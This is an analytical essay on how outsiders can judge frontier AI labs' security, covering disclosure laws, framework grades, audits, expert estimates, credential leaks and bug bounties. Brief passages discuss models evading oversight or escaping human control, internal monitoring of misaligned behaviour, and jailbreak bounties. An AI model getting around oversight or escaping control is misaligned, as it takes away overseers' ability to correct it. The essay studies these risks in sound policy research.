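A failure in Anthropic's safeguards shows how an honest description of controls can still mislead. In May 2025, Anthropic announced classifiers to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that those classifiers didn't run on contractors' traffic from that month until April 2026. Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap, and the setting that switched off the classifiers also switched off the record of what they would have flagged. Security controls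 can have similar exceptions. In the ASL-3 report, Anthropic listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as remaining work.

Readers can partly check a company's security plans against its later reports. In October 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding list of controls it intended to have for ASL-3. Seven months later it reported that several were in place, including approved-software lists, two-person authorisation and decoy systems to detect intruders. It didn't mention the planned sweeps of its offices for listening devices, but it described only some of its controls, so the sweeps may have been happening anyway.

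Outsiders can verify a few of these statements. They can ask for the certificates behind Anthropic's claims to meet standards such as ISO 27001, and they can compare each roadmap deadline with the archive. They could also count Anthropic's product releases between April and early summer to check for a slowdown, although already finished features might still have come out. Anyone can look up whether a company has set its public internet records to stop forged email, one of the problems Brockman had on his website. Outsiders cannot see the controls that matter most for protecting model weights, such as who has standing access and how fast data can leave.

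## What the law makes companies disclose

Several laws now require the largest AI companies to describe their security, mostly their policies and oversight, and regulators can fine a company whose description is false. None of these laws requires a company to publish how many security staff it has or what it spends on them. Companies give some of the most useful information only to regulators.

### State laws in the US

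California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main security requirement applies only to large frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and update it at least once a year. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

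That wording covers sabotage and insiders as well as theft by outsiders. But it sets no minimum level of protection, and a company doesn't have to say which attackers it expects to stop. It also leaves out training methods and customer data. The law firm ZwillGen notes that companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain the nature of a redaction where they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

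Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) contrasts California's SB 53 with New York's original RAISE Act, which would have required companies to have reasonable cybersecurity protections. The criticism is fair, but SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework as well as write one, and prohibits materially false or misleading statements about whether it does. This makes vague promises safer than specific ones. Skipping two-person approval for access to weights breaks the law if the company promised it, but may not if the company promised only "appropriate access controls."

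California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $1 million every 16 minutes. Anthropic would probably worry more about bad publicity than about the penalty.

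SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the theft of model weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights and used them for research, the developer might not have to report the theft.

New York's law changed considerably before taking effect. The version the governor signed in December 2025 called for a protocol with reasonable "administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The law was amended in March 2026, and the new security clause, given in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, closely matches California's. Companies must also describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their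 own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. This requirement is the most relevant to containment.

Illinois' SB 315 goes further by requiring independent audits. The requirement begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The developer must give the auditor all necessary materials, and the auditor must follow the developer's security rules (DLA Piper, 2026). The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and must send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general (Carahsoft, *IL AI Safety Measures Act*). The developer must also keep the report for the life of the model plus five years (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

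| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Published framework covers security | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

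The audits test whether a company complies with the law's framework requirements. These set no minimum level of security, so a company with modest security goals could pass. The audits would still be a real improvement, because until 2028 no state requires anyone outside a company to check whether its description of its security is true.

Illinois also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates for the employee who reported a problem and quarterly summaries for directors. A security engineer who finds an unprotected copy of the weights could report it through this channel, but the public wouldn't hear about the report.

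Outsiders can do little to enforce these laws. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois and New York expressly rule out private lawsuits. In California, only the attorney general can seek fines, but employees can sue over retaliation for whistleblowing.

Federal rules could eventually replace parts of the state system. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois will publish a list of federal requirements that are at least as strict as its own, and companies can satisfy the corresponding state duties by complying with them. DLA Piper describes a federal bill, still a discussion draft in July, under which the government would license auditors for large developers.

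### The EU AI Act

Unlike the state laws, the EU's law requires companies to have security, not only to describe it. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US states.

A code of practice sets out one way to comply. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter must set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders. They must also report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights, within five days of learning of it, even if no one has been hurt.

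The code also comes closest to addressing staff and budgets. Signatories agree that management will give the people responsible for systemic risk appropriate human, financial and computing resources. The code sets no figure, and "appropriate" is as vague as Anthropic's "sufficient resources". But the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can ask a company how it interprets the word.

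Signatories give the AI Office their full framework and a report on each model, but they have to publish only summaries, and only where doing so is necessary to reduce systemic risk. They can leave out anything that would weaken their security.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it, so it has to show by other means that its security is adequate.

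The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, and it sent its first binding requests for information that month. These requests can cover anything the Commission needs to judge compliance, which could include security staffing. Answers are confidential, so a company could give the Commission a precise headcount without disclosing it publicly.

The Commission can fine a provider for violations that include supplying incorrect or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, cites press figures that put Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $4.6 billion. At that revenue, its maximum fine would be about $138 million, 46 times the largest fine for a single violation in Illinois.

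### Securities rules

Companies listed on US stock exchanges have separate disclosure duties, meant to protect investors. Under rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023, a company must describe in its annual report how it identifies and manages material cybersecurity risks. It must also say whether it uses outside assessors, how its board oversees these risks, which managers are responsible for them, and what expertise those managers have. The rules don't require it to disclose the size of its security staff or budget.

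A listed company must also report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The US attorney general can delay the report if disclosure would endanger national security or public safety. Because the rule depends on materiality, one company might have to report a theft that another would not. The theft of a frontier model would almost certainly be material to a company that sells little else. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, so its lawyers could more easily argue that the theft of one Gemini model wasn't material to the whole group.

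False statements can lead to SEC penalties and lawsuits by investors. In 2024, the technology company Unisys agreed to pay $4 million after the SEC accused it of describing cyber risks as hypothetical when it had already suffered intrusions. But the SEC doesn't check every claim in advance. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, carries the standard warning that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

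A company can meet the disclosure rules without revealing how many security staff it has. Alphabet's annual report for 2024 mentions teams of dedicated privacy, safety and security professionals and gives the job titles of the senior staff who lead them. It doesn't give the size of the teams or the number of members who protect Google DeepMind's models.

Anthropic's prospectus, filed publicly on 26 October 2026, has more about threats to AI labs in particular. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warns of theft by nation states and by insiders, including people hired under a false identity and employees pressured into sharing data. These warnings match the threats that security researchers describe, but they don't show how well Anthropic defends against them. Companies have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of, because doing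 so makes it harder for investors to claim later that nobody warned them.

The length of the risk section isn't much of a guide either. Anthropic's takes up 93 of 335 pages, or 28%. The one from SpaceX, which owns xAI and listed in June, takes up 38 of more than 250, or at most 15%, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The difference could reflect different businesses or more cautious lawyers.

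The most useful security disclosure in the prospectus is that Anthropic delayed the initial training of a new frontier model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against the theft of weights and intellectual property (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*, 2026). Anthropic told investors that such pauses could reduce its revenue and let competitors get ahead. A delay that puts revenue at risk is better evidence that a company takes security seriously than a stated commitment to it. The delay also suggests that Anthropic didn't consider its existing protections good enough for the new model.

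A prospectus might understate a company's willingness to spend on security, because investors may not like the cost. thezvi thinks Anthropic used its prospectus to play down how much it would sacrifice for safety and to sound like a normal company. If he is right, Anthropic's statements about safety to investors and to the public are biased in opposite directions, so both are worth reading.

The filing also gives a better total headcount for estimating the size of Anthropic's security staff. thezvi reports that the company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. To keep security at 5.2% of employees, its share in 2025, Anthropic would need about 276 security staff, roughly 170 more than it had in early February. The filing discloses that computing and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the first half of the year, but securities rules don't require a similar figure for security.

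Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), so the rule on material incidents now applies to it. It must also describe its cybersecurity processes and oversight in its first annual report, which is probably due by the end of March 2027.

OpenAI is at an earlier stage. Engadget's *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public* reported in June that the company had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus. The SEC can read the draft's account of OpenAI's security risks, but the public can't unless the company goes ahead with a listing. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) gives 2027 as the earliest likely year for a listing.

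### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is a voluntary promise, not a law, and no regulator can fine a company for ignoring it. A signatory that publicly lied about keeping to it could still be liable under ordinary rules against deceiving investors or consumers.

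### Who falls under which rules

The largest American developers fall under nearly all of these laws. Google is subject to the state laws, the EU Act and the securities rules, so it has the most to file, but its filings to investors cover the whole group. Anthropic has also been subject to all three since its listing, and its filings cover a single AI business.

Small start-ups usually have no AI-specific security duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers under New York law. The same exemption covers many of the data vendors and evaluators that hold a lab's secrets. California's legislators acknowledge, in findings reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that smaller companies' models may pose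 significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be necessary.

Disclosure requirements vary more among Chinese developers. The laws apply partly according to how much computation a model's training used, so efficient training can keep a strong model below the thresholds. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is about a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Later models may have used much more. DeepSeek is also private, so it has no annual report for investors. Alibaba has shares listed in New York and must describe its cybersecurity processes to the SEC, but its report, like Alphabet's, covers the whole group.

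| Type of firm | Main security disclosure duties in December 2026 | What the public can read | What may go only to regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed stand-alone lab (Anthropic) | California, EU, SEC | Framework, prospectus, material incidents | Full EU framework; answers to the Commission |
| Private stand-alone lab (OpenAI) | California, EU | Framework | The same, plus the draft prospectus |
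| Lab inside a listed group (Google DeepMind) | California, EU, SEC | Framework; annual report on the whole group | Full EU framework; answers to the Commission |
| Chinese developer | Depends on computing power, where it offers its models and where it is listed | Sometimes a group's annual report | Filings with Chinese authorities |
| Small start-up or private supplier | Usually none of these | Whatever it chooses to publish | Usually nothing under these laws |

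## What outside graders, auditors and experts conclude

People outside the companies judge their security in three ways. Graders score the policies that companies publish, so the grades mostly measure how well companies write about security. Auditors inspect companies' internal systems and records. Experts make estimates from what they know of the field, and they put leading labs at about SL2 or SL3 on RAND's scale, which isn't enough to stop a leading state's hackers. There doesn't appear to be a published audit that confirms or refutes these estimates.

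### Grades for published frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the non-profit SaferAI, grades the frontier safety frameworks of 12 companies. Its 65 criteria are based on risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It refers to security as "containment measures", meaning controls that prevent someone from stealing a model, or a model from copying itself outside the company's systems.

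The score for security measures normally depends 60% on how precisely the framework defines the measures for each level of risk, and 40% on whether the company offers proof in advance that those measures will be good enough. Graders choose from seven marks between 0% and 100%.

Amazon had the highest score of the 12, 74%, based on 90% for precision (weighted 60%) and 50% for proof (weighted 40%). It wrote nearly three pages about its security infrastructure, named specific encryption standards, and described using formal methods (mathematical proofs about how a system behaves) to check some of its measures. xAI got zero because it wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards".

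Stelling and colleagues separately scored whether a framework states how secure the company must be once its models reach a given capability ("security targets" in the table).

| Company | Security measures | Security targets | Whole framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 74% | 25% | 18% |
| Microsoft | 49% | 25% | 18% |
| Anthropic | 40% | 30% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 40% | 5% | 33% |
| G42 | 34% | 45% | 24% |
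| NVIDIA | 30% | 13% | 16% |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 63% | 20% |
| Cohere | 19% | 13% | 8% |
| Meta | 10% | 38% | 21% |
| Magic | 6% | 25% | 11% |
| xAI | 0% | 13% | 16% |
| Naver | 0% | 5% | 10% |

Companies' scores for their security targets often differ from their scores for the measures to meet them. Google DeepMind has the clearest targets, because it ties its capability thresholds to RAND's security levels, but it gives little detail on how it will meet them. Amazon gives more detail on its measures, but its targets are less clear. OpenAI describes its measures for one tier of models in detail, but it doesn't state what level of security would be sufficient.

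The overall score is a poor guide to either security score, because the two together make up only about 6% of the total when the weights are multiplied out. Amazon has the best score for security measures but only matches the median overall. Anthropic ranks first overall, at 34%, mostly because of other things, such as governance and how often it tests its models.

Small differences in scores don't mean much. If the graders had given Anthropic 75% for precision instead of 50%, its score for security measures would have risen from 40% to 55%, above Microsoft's.

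### Why a full document can outscore a better team

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with a strong security team and a short framework will get a low score. They graded only the frameworks, leaving out research papers and reports on individual models, partly because large companies publish more of these and would have had an advantage.

Anthropic's 2025 report on activating ASL-3 described limits on outbound data and two-person authorisation, but it earned no marks because it wasn't part of the framework. The graders used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which sets out the older ASL-2 measures in detail and describes ASL-3 mainly by the results it should achieve. Anthropic's score of 40% therefore reflects a standard it had already moved beyond more than the controls on its best models.

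The scores can also be too generous, because a company may not follow its own framework. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the usual report on them. Even a company that keeps its promises can score well with badly designed controls, since the graders check whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process works.

Stelling and colleagues reply that companies ought to document these practices publicly, and that a low-scoring framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. That is a reasonable standard for a document meant to hold a company to account, but the score doesn't measure how hard it would be to steal from the company.

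A company could keep its security controls confidential and still score 90% if its framework set out a strong process for independent experts to verify them. The mark for that process replaces the other two when it is higher. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest mark for outside verification, 25%, so secrecy alone doesn't explain the low scores.

SaferAI discloses one conflict of interest. It helped write the framework of G42, a company that finished third overall and got the top mark for describing its security targets in words.

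### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers far more than frameworks but has even less on security. The July edition rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts assigned the grades. Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI came second with 2.28 points, which the institute lists as a C in its table and a C+ in its text. Google DeepMind got a C and Meta a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

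None of the Future of Life Institute's 37 indicators directly measures how well a company protects its model weights. The institute says it cannot assess practices such as investment in cybersecurity to protect weights, because companies rarely disclose them. It instead looks at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models, which mostly concerns what users might do with the models.

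A few indicators come near the subject:

- "Risk Treatment" covers the security measures promised in a company's framework, along with its safeguards.
- "Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions" asks whether a company can detect and prevent misaligned behaviour when it uses its own models, and is the closest to containment of agents.
- "User Privacy" includes protecting user data from exposure, but by models and not by burglars.
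- "Bug Bounties for System Vulnerabilities" sounds like network security, but it is about rewards for finding safety problems in how models behave.

Security is only part of the Risk Treatment indicator, which would make up about 4% of a company's overall grade if reviewers weighted the four indicators in the frameworks area equally. No company got above a D+ in the area that includes internal monitoring. That area also covers long-term safety strategy, which drew most of the reviewers' criticism, so its grades don't measure containment alone.

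The index and the SaferAI scores aren't fully independent, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for the frameworks area. Even so, SaferAI scores Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while the index places Meta well below it. The index also counts safety research and other evidence outside the companies' frameworks, and Google DeepMind does better than Meta on these.

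The institute is a non-profit with its own policy goals, and its grade depends partly on indicators that have nothing to do with security. One rewards companies for endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe, and another rewards them for answering the institute's survey.

### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 test

Many companies answer questions about their security by citing a certificate or an auditor's report. The two most common are SOC 2 and ISO 27001, and business customers often want to see one before signing a contract.

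For SOC 2, an accounting firm examines the company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. In a Type 1 report, the firm gives an opinion on whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, typically three months to a year, and is much more informative.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing security. The company assesses its own risks, compares its controls with a reference list of 93, and justifies leaving any out. An outside certifier checks that the company has this system and uses it. The certificate lasts three years, with smaller checks in between.

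Both are decent evidence that a company does the basics, such as removing access when somebody leaves. Neither specifies an attacker that the company must be able to stop, and neither requires anyone to try to break in the way a state would. The company also chooses what the examination covers, so the statement of scope matters more than the fact that the company passed. A certificate might apply to the product customers use but not to the research cluster where engineers train the next model.

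Auditors also check samples. Suppose a company requires two people to approve access to its weights, and staff skip the second approval 2% of the time. An auditor who checks 25 random requests has a 60% chance (0.98²⁵) of finding no skipped approvals. Missing such lapses may be acceptable for office laptops, but a thief needs only one of them to get the weights.

### Audits with inside access

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors verify a company's claims about safety and security, and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover four kinds of risk, one of which is information security, including the theft of models and user data. Auditors would also examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm inside it even if the model is never released.

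The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. They are separate from RAND's security levels, so a company could have a very thorough audit that finds its security to be poor.

| Level | What the auditors can conclude | Is it possible now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company tells them | Yes; it matches the best current practice |
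| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more confidential information and less reliance on the company's statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | A broad range of systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived them in any way that matters | Not yet |

The auditors would need access to model internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates its computing power, governance records and staff. To check how well the weights are protected, they would presumably also need a list of the accounts that can access them. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to a few auditors, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

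They also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change. This matters a lot for security because an auditor could correctly report that every copy of the weights is in a protected area, and an engineer could make another copy outside it the following week.

If a company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, using standard contracts, and having a body oversee the auditors, like the one that oversees accounting firms in the US. They also have an interest in seeing the proposal adopted. Brundage works at AVERI, which promotes this kind of auditing, and some co-authors work for organisations that test AI models or certify products and could get more business as a result.

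Companies probably have outside security reviews that they keep private. Anthropic, for example, uses outside penetration testers, and OpenAI's framework calls for independent security audits of models it rates as highly capable, though that commitment doesn't show that an audit has taken place. Brundage and colleagues observe that most outside assessments still rely on public information, and that developers who give assessors more access can influence the timing, scope and publication of their work. Illinois won't require independent audits until 2028, so even a redacted audit may not be public for some time.

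### Expert estimates on RAND's scale

The best-known estimate comes from Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022 and then led Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. In a February 2024 talk, published as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, he made an "informed guess" that most labs were between SL2 and SL3, and said this might vary considerably by company.

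Ladish based his estimate on experience rather than an inspection. When he and a colleague were Anthropic's only security staff, both worked on security part time. By the time of the talk, the team had grown to a few dozen, but he had left more than a year earlier. He doesn't appear to have had a product to sell, though Palisade tries to persuade policymakers that AI is dangerous, and a reassuring estimate wouldn't have helped its case.

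His main argument was that companies' incentive to protect valuable property might get them to SL3, or in some cases SL4, but probably not to SL5. He guessed that SL5 would cost about a third of an AI company's total budget and might take five years of research, so a company that paid for it would fall behind competitors that didn't.

The cost figure was a rough guess in 2024 and is probably well out of date. At the rate Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, a third of its budget would be about $6 billion a year or more. SL5 would be very expensive, but its cost needn't rise in proportion to spending on chips. The argument about incentives holds as long as the cost is large and most of the benefit goes to other people, and both still seem true.

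A more recent newsletter post, *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), gives a slightly higher estimate, putting frontier companies at "broadly equivalent" to SL3. It cites published controls and reported lapses, not an inspection, and includes no statement of commercial interests. According to the post, some of Anthropic's controls, such as allowing only approved software, are closer to SL4, but the company's recent mistakes show a low baseline of security. In one case, outsiders reached an unreleased model through a contractor's access.

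Those two judgements don't fit together well. SL3 looks high for Anthropic, because its own standard leaves out some of the insiders that SL3 is meant to stop, and having several SL4 controls doesn't make up for that. "SL2, with some controls from higher levels" may be a better description, though only someone with inside access could say for sure.

The experts have better support for their claim that no leading lab could reliably stop a top-priority operation by a leading state. Ladish thought so in 2024, and the newsletter's estimate implies it. Anthropic has also admitted it, which is stronger evidence than another outside guess because a company has little to gain from admitting this.

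The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted for their July 2026 agenda for the field ranked developing ways to audit AI companies and systems seventh in importance, and specifications for top-tier red-teaming second in cost-effectiveness. These rankings suggest that outside assessment is immature, since experts wouldn't give such high priority to developing methods that already existed. The agenda doesn't rate any company.

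Commercial interests affect this agenda more than they do the other expert work. Irregular, the security firm that could gain from more auditing, also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another co-author, Everett Smith, co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents and could benefit from the recommendations on agents. RAND had independent reviewers check whether these interests had skewed the method or the conclusions. This was sensible, though most of the recommendations would be reasonable even if nobody profited from them.

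Agreement between outside experts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the field is small. Dan Lahav and Sella Nevo, who worked on RAND's scale, also co-wrote the agenda, and Ladish says talking to them influenced his thinking. Two of the SaferAI graders co-wrote the auditing proposal, as did Robert Trager, who sat on the AI Safety Index panel.

### Replies to the assessments

Companies usually reply that publishing more would help attackers. That justifies some redactions, but it is a weaker reason for hiding that a control exists. Amazon, for example, named its encryption standards, and an attacker who knows them still can't decrypt anything without the keys.

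This reply is also weaker against audits than against public grading. Brundage and colleagues agree that many details should stay confidential, so they want auditors to see them and the public to get only a summary. The remaining risk is that auditors would hold details of the company's weaknesses and become targets themselves. Ladish describes how Chinese hackers stole plans for the F-35 fighter by first getting into less secure companies involved in the project. Attackers could use an audit firm with poor security in the same way, so a firm's defences need checking before it gets access.

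Another objection is that detailed public commitments make companies follow a checklist instead of thinking about risk. Anthropic made a similar argument when it dropped specific controls from its policy for future models. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexibility may suit a framework meant to help a company learn. But if regulators are supposed to enforce the framework, as in California, the commitments must be specific enough for them to tell when a company has broken one.

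Ratings on RAND's scale cover only the theft of weights, as a company could fairly object, but broader assessments wouldn't necessarily make the companies look better. Stelling and colleagues separately graded plans for dealing with models that might escape human control, and the median score was 6%, lower than for security or safeguards. The Future of Life Institute found that only OpenAI had disclosed how outside testing of its models relates to their use inside the company. OpenAI said that outside testers finished only after its own staff had been using the models widely for some time.

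## What technical tests and security incidents reveal

Outsiders can also test a company's security without asking permission, by searching for keys and flaws it has left in public view. These tests show what a company does, which may differ from what it writes down, and they can be used on start-ups that publish no framework and file nothing with regulators. They can't cover the systems where a lab keeps its weights. Incidents sometimes reveal a little about those systems, but only if somebody notices the incident and makes it public.

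### Leaked credentials

Programmers sometimes paste a password or an API key (a code that lets a program use an online service) into their software and then publish the software by mistake. The cloud security company Wiz searched for such leaks at the private companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list that includes Anthropic and many smaller firms. Its *Exposure Report*, released in November 2025, found that 65% of the companies with a presence on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, had leaked at least one credential that Wiz could verify.

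Ordinary scanners mostly check a company's current public code. Wiz also searched old versions, copies that users had deleted, and automatic logs. It then searched employees' personal accounts, which it identified partly from the projects they had contributed to. It also looked for AI service keys that common scanners don't recognise.

Some of the leaks were serious. One company, which Wiz doesn't name, had exposed a token that gave access to about 1,000 of its private models, and its employees' keys revealed the training data for many models. At LangChain, which makes tools for building AI applications, leaked keys let anyone list the organisation's members, which could help someone plan a phishing attack but is much less damaging. The 65% figure includes both companies, so it doesn't measure how many companies' models could have been stolen.

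Wiz's 65% figure also doesn't cover the whole list, because it leaves out "the few" companies without a GitHub presence. Wiz doesn't say how many there were. If there were four, 65% would be 30 of 46 companies, or 60% of the full 50. SecureWorld's *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds* (2025) applied the 65% to the entire list.

Larger companies have more chances to leak something. If each employee independently had a 1% chance of exposing a key, a company with 14 employees would have a 13% chance of at least one leak, and a company with 300 would have a 95% chance. But the smallest company with a leak had no public code of its own and 14 members on GitHub, while a company with 60 public projects and 28 members had no leaks. Wiz reasonably takes the larger company's clean record as a sign that good credential management can prevent leaks.

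The companies' responses are arguably more worrying than the leaks. One careless employee can cause a leak even at a careful company, but if the company can't receive warnings, a working key may stay online for months. Almost half of Wiz's warnings either didn't reach the company or got no reply, though LangChain and ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, fixed their leaks promptly.

Wiz began with the hypothesis that any AI company with a big enough presence on GitHub "DEFINITELY has exposed secrets". It sells security software, recommends that AI companies scan for leaks, and offers readers a demonstration of its product. Google, which had agreed to buy Wiz by then, competes with several companies on the list but isn't on it, because the list covers only private firms. The leaks are real, but these interests give Wiz a reason to emphasise the share of companies with any leak over the share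 with a dangerous one.

There doesn't appear to be a newer edition of the Wiz scan. GitGuardian, which also sells scanning tools, counted 28.65 million new credentials in public GitHub code in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Code contributions rose 43% over the same period, so leaks per contribution fell about 6%. Because that count covers all of GitHub, it doesn't show whether AI companies have improved.

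### Bug bounties

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied how 264 AI vendors, chosen from product lists by the research firm Gartner, receive reports of security flaws from outsiders. Of these vendors, 40% ran a paid bug bounty, 16% accepted reports under published rules but didn't pay for them, and 8% gave only a contact address. The other 36% had no public channel, which makes Wiz's trouble in reaching companies less surprising.

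Most of the firms without a channel are smaller and more specialised. Only 8% of companies that provide their own models had no channel, compared with 68% of vendors of data science platforms. Some firms without a channel may pay testers privately. About a quarter of all the firms without one published other information about their security.

Bounties mainly cover company security and put much less emphasis on safeguards. Nine of the 10 policies that mentioned model extraction, which includes copying a model's weights or architecture, accepted reports of it. Only three of the 11 that mentioned jailbreaks (ways to get a model to answer requests it should refuse) accepted reports of them. Google rejected them partly on the grounds that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to fix completely.

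Some developers have separate bounties for their safeguards. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) seeks jailbreaks that work across many requests. OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty for safety and abuse risks in March. It pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek. Anyone comparing bounty totals needs to know which kind of programme each total comes from.

OpenAI's security bounty has the best public documentation. It began in April 2023 and had accepted reports of 50 flaws by mid-June, paying an average of $786 each, according to The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*. eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025) gives a total of 209 by late March 2025. A year later the total was 417, and the average payout over the previous three months was $590.95, according to the technology news site DIGIT.

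OpenAI therefore rewarded about as many reports in the third year as in the first two combined. Its security didn't necessarily get worse, because researchers had more reason to look after OpenAI raised the top reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, and they also had more products to examine. The increase could even be a good sign, since OpenAI could fix each flaw once it had the report.

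The low average payout suggests that most of the flaws were minor. If the two published averages are typical, OpenAI paid roughly $250,000 to $330,000 over three years, about a year's salary for one of its application security engineers. These figures offer little reassurance, because the people most likely to find a route to the weights may prefer to use or sell it rather than report it.

Rule changes can also make report counts from different periods hard to compare. In May 2026, Anthropic closed its separate vulnerability disclosure programme and told researchers to send reports to its bug bounty instead (Anthropic, 2026). If the bounty then receives more reports, some of the increase will be due to this change.

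### What outside tests can reach

A credential scan requires only a company's name and its public traces, so it can cover a start-up with 14 people, no security job openings and too few staff profiles to analyse. It can also cover foreign companies. Wiz's tools recognise keys from Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax, though a search of GitHub would miss code that their staff keep on Chinese sites.

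Outside testing has exposed a serious lapse at a Chinese developer that no job posting or safety framework would have revealed. In January 2025, researchers from the same security company found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it after the researchers reported it.

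Outside researchers still cannot test the controls that protect a lab's weights, and bounty rules limit testing further. According to Piao and colleagues, 60% of the policies that mention AI list prohibited actions, and ten vendors run private programmes whose scope only invited researchers can see.

Some published security scores cover even more firms but involve no testing. In 2026, the technology publication Cybernews ranked 500 AI companies in 36 countries, which averaged 32 out of 100 for security. Orosa's *Cybernews Ranks 500 AI Firms, Security Only Averages 32 of 100* explains that the security score checks for a bug bounty, an ISO 27001 or SOC 2 certification, and a trust page. A company with none of these would score zero, even if its private controls were excellent. Two of the ranking's four advisory board members work for the company that owns Cybernews.

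### Jailbreak tests

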